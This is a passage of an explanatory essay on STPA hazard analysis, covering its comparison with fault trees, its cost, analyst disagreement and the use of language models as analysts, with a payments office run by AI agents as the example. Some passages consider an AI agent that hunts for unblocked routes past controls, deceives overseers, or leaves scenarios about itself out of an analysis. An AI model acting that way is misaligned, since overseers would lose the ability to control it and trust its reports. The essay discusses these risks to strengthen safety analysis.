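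One assumption in the payments office is that the approvers have, for each supplier, a phone number that no fraudster could have changed. The record should state what would show this to be false and who is watching for it.

An analysis can pass all these checks and still change nothing. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become a ritual, and that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. A reviewer could pick a recent change to the system and ask what the analysts revised because of it. Reviewers also need influence. Experiments with an appointed devil's advocate have found little effect when the rest of the team regards the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think it matters whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff don't have to argue for them again each time.

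### Comparisons with older methods

Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to judge STPA by counting how many it prevents. A company that has one every ten years on average has about a 90% chance of avoiding one in any given year, even without analysing its hazards. Researchers therefore compare what STPA and other hazard analysis methods find, and STPA's developers have made several of these comparisons themselves.

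In 2004, Leveson compared STPA with a fault tree for TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. She chose TCAS II partly because MITRE, a research organisation, had already produced what she considered a first-rate fault tree for the US Federal Aviation Administration. She concluded that STPA was more comprehensive and complete. But she had invented STPA and judged the results herself. She also did her analysis after MITRE's, so only she had the chance to improve on the other analysis.

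In 2012, Thomas instead looked for gaps in existing fault trees. One, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, left out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice an alert that appears. Another, for a proposed airspace procedure, included a controller who checks the difference in aircraft speeds incorrectly, but not one who never checks it.

Thomas attributed such gaps to the technique. A fault tree records the causes an analyst has thought of, but includes no model of the system to check them against. It also has no rule for when to stop. One branch ended with a controller mistaking an alert for a false alarm, and left out why this might happen, such as earlier false alarms. These are good criticisms, but Thomas chose the examples and reproduced only part of each tree. The examples also don't prove that a team using STPA would have found the missing events, although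 STPA's questions about feedback would have prompted the team to look for them.

Thomas makes the same general criticism of FMEA, because it also explains accidents by failures. A team that used FMEA on the constructed payments office, asking how each agent could fail, could easily miss the 10:15 payment to an unconfirmed account, since both agents did what the office had asked. But a careful analyst might list "relies on an out-of-date confirmation" as a way for the payments agent to fail. Whether the team found the problem would depend on how broadly it defined failure, so a fair comparison needs skilled users of both methods.

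Counting findings can also mislead. The office's table for releasing a payment had 18 hazardous entries, which the analysts condensed into four UCAs, so two teams with the same knowledge could report 18 findings or four. A fair trial with separate teams would therefore also need judges to merge duplicates without knowing which method produced each finding. The researchers would later check both lists against the system's actual incidents. Leveson herself acknowledges that few comparisons with a leading rival are scientific, which suggests that such trials are uncommon.

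Thomas's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024) concerns US aviation. It too is a developer's assessment of his own method, so it is not an independent check.

People other than STPA's developers have also applied it, but most did not compare it with anything else. The PHASE study, for example, showed that STPA could be used on machine learning but did not compare it with an alternative. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius analysed a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Starting from a list of 18 hazards, he worked through selected scenarios and found organisational causes, such as security staff who lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown. He did not test the analysis on a live system, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

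### What an analysis costs

STPA can produce a lot of material from a small system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues give the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. If there are four types of unsafe control action (UCA) for each control action, and four types of scenario for each UCA, analysts could have 80 UCAs and 320 scenarios to write and maintain. In this calculation the work grows in proportion to the number of control actions, although the researchers warn of exponential growth. The growth is exponential when analysts list combinations of actions.

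By the same calculation, the original payments office, with eight control actions, could have 32 UCAs and 128 scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios would take 32 hours to write. Drawing the control structure, choosing remedies and testing them would take longer.

The best-known evidence that the analysis is worth the effort comes from Google. *STPA at Google* (Mylius, Falzone and Thomas, 2021) describes a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" meant half their hours, the pilot took the equivalent of five months of one engineer's full-time work, which is little effort for that benefit if the claim is right.

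But the claim is a judgement about what would have happened, and Thomas helped develop the method. It's easier to connect a defect to an incident once the incident is known. A team that found the defect before the incident would also have had to recognise it as important and persuade someone to fix it. The pilot did not show what two equally able engineers would have found in five months with another method.

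Critics of STPA also say that it would slow down companies that work under pressure, and that few people know how to use it. Mylius replies that analysts can begin with one important loss and examine only the unsafe actions that could lead to it. They would still need a detailed control structure, but they could reuse much of it later. He also points out that defects cost more to fix late in development. He thinks someone who works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

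He proposes that an AI company try STPA on a single threat. One or two people would do the analysis, record how long it took, and compare the results with the hazards the company already knew about. This trial would give useful figures on cost, but it would probably make STPA look better than it is unless the company gave the same number of other staff the same time to extend the existing analysis without STPA.

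### Analysts who disagree

Two teams can use STPA on the same system and produce different results. Critics see this as a sign that STPA is subjective. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) agree that experts' opinions can make its results inconsistent or biased, but they consider this a limitation of safety analysis in general. An analyst using a fault tree also chooses what to include, even if the result is a precise probability.

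If the teams work separately, their disagreement can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios for the payments office and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios, the total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so both have missed about ten.

This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, but both teams are likely to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones. Matching the lists is also difficult. The first version of the comparison in Constitutional Meta-STPA reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. If the two human teams recognised only 10 of their 20 shared scenarios as the same, the estimated total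 would double to 120.

Such an estimate cannot prove that an analysis is complete. STPA cannot prove this either, because it covers only the commands in the diagram. A reviewer can reasonably ask for evidence of a serious search, such as a second team's list, a comparison with past incidents, or a review of the diagram with the people who do the work.

### Working without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so the head of finance can't use it to decide whether to spend money first on tackling forged accounts or duplicate invoices. Its supporters reply that such estimates would often be worthless. Thomas notes that fault tree analysts often rely on expert judgement for human errors because they have little data. Experts tend to be overconfident and to differ widely from one another, and critics of the methods for correcting this say they make experts' estimates more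 alike but no more accurate. Simulators don't solve the problem, because people behave differently when there are no real consequences.

This is a good argument against false precision, but the office still has to decide what to do first. If it fixes forged accounts before duplicate invoices, it has made a judgement about likelihood and severity, even if nobody wrote it down. The office should use data where it has them. It can count false alerts and late confirmations, and measure how often the checking agent misses a planted forgery. It has no such record for an agent that conceals its aims, so it would be more honest to give a range of opinions, with reasons, than a single figure.

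### An AI that looks for the gaps

Every gap in the analysis is more serious if the controlled AI acts strategically. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to make a wrong payment and the office has blocked 95 of them. A random mistake would get through one time in 20, but an agent that wanted to make the payment and could look for an open route might get through every time.

Kroll and colleagues write that analysts in systems safety should generally assume the people operating a system act in good faith and do their best with the information they have. This assumption helps investigators look beyond blame, but it is unreliable when someone is deliberately working against the system.

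STPA doesn't depend on the assumption, and Mylius includes scenarios in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers. However, he only answers objections about cost, expertise and subjectivity, and doesn't explain how an analysis with unavoidable gaps would hold up against an agent that searches for them. The most useful addition would be people who try to break the controls and are free to ignore the analysts' diagram. The analysts would then add any route these people found to the control structure. The real agent might still be better at breaking the controls than they are, or have information they lack.

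### When a detailed analysis looks like safety

Kroll and colleagues support using systems-safety methods on AI and consider STAMP promising, but they warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. An analysis is valid only inside the boundary its analysts drew, however detailed it is. The payments office has left leaks of bank details out of its analysis, so adding more scenarios about wrong payments would not make suppliers' data any safer.

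They also ask whether the method needs to change for AI systems that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. The payment program has a rule that an engineer can compare with R-1. But if the checking agent learned to recognise forgeries from past letters, nobody wrote down what counts as a forgery or which kinds the examples left out. An analyst can still require the agent to detect forged requests, but has no written rule to check against that requirement.

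Ordinary software enforces R-1, which partly avoids the problem. That isn't possible when the safeguard is the agent's learned judgement, as it is for a forgery convincing enough to fool an approver on the phone. In that case, the analysts can record which kinds of letter the agent learned from, treat all other kinds as untested, and plan for the agent to miss some forgeries. Kroll and colleagues leave the wider question to future research.

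They also ask whether describing social harms in engineering terms leaves out too much. L-2, the harm of late payment, covers both a large supplier that is mildly annoyed and a small one that can't pay its staff. The analysts could split L-2 into two losses, but they would first have to hear from the small supplier.

An older dispute concerns whether extra safeguards help at all. Charles Perrow, whose term "system accidents" Leveson adopted, argued that accidents arise from complexity and that added controls can increase it. In a small example, the automatic hold in R-2 stopped some bad payments but created a new way to delay good ones. Leveson holds that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it, and Kroll and colleagues agree. Leveson's first preference is to remove the hazard from the design, which reduces both the danger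 and the complexity.

### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about many commands, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Qi and colleagues made an early attempt with ChatGPT in 2023. They used two systems that human experts had already analysed, an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand, and tried three ways of working:

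- They gave ChatGPT one short request for the whole analysis.
- They led it through the steps without questioning its answers.
- They had experts examine each answer and use it to write the next question.

Given one request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the human experts had found. The other two approaches found everything in the human analyses and more. The closest collaboration did best but took the most time and skill. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the improvement, because the researchers did not give the same experts equal time without it.

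They also tested different wordings of the request on 38 control actions. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain request. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general-purpose prompt, so the model seemed to make fewer mistakes by giving fewer answers. The study, now mainly of historical interest, covered only one version of ChatGPT, and its detailed tests covered only the third step of STPA.

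Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results in 2025. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples from the handbook, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated the answers:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
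| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for scenarios overstates their quality. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned hazards that the handbook had taken from other systems, and the raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The first five scenarios the researchers list all begin with a malfunction, error or structural failure, so that sample would do badly if tested for scenarios in which nothing breaks.

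The ratings also show only how many of the model's answers were good, not how many important ones it left out. The researchers acknowledge that the case study was small, that the raters may have made mistakes, and that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook during training.

Constitutional Meta-STPA uses fixed slots to deal with omissions more directly. It also checks the finished text for vague constraints, unverified safety standards and claims of completeness. It blocks the PDF and email versions of the report until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. Cody Fleming, who devised STECA, is one of its developers.

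*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested the tool with models from five companies on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeating the runs with four of the models usually changed the totals little, so a short list can be as repeatable as a long one. No safety engineers scored the same analyses, so nobody knows how many of the extra UCAs were useful.

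The slots can also give a false impression of coverage. One model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". The tool left a trace of this, but a reviewer who only counted the filled slots would have missed the gaps.

A separate experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or missing types of unsafe action. Adding 21 principles written for the tool raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The gain is large, but the principles include instructions to avoid many of the mistakes that the requests were meant to provoke. The researchers also report that, in an early run, the tool appeared to find all eight hazards specific to AI analysis tools only with the full set of principles. When they repeated the test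 with fixed settings, it found three with the full set and six with no principles.

Language models therefore save time on drafting but leave more for people to review. If an engineer needs five minutes to judge each UCA, 45 take under four hours and 183 take about 15 hours. A tired reviewer may start to accept plausible entries, as the raters did when they approved the satellite scenario.

An AI analyst built on the same model as the agent it analyses may share that agent's blind spots, and so may a checking agent built on that model. If the model had its own aims, it would also have a reason to leave out scenarios about itself. People would still have to look for scenarios that no model mentioned.
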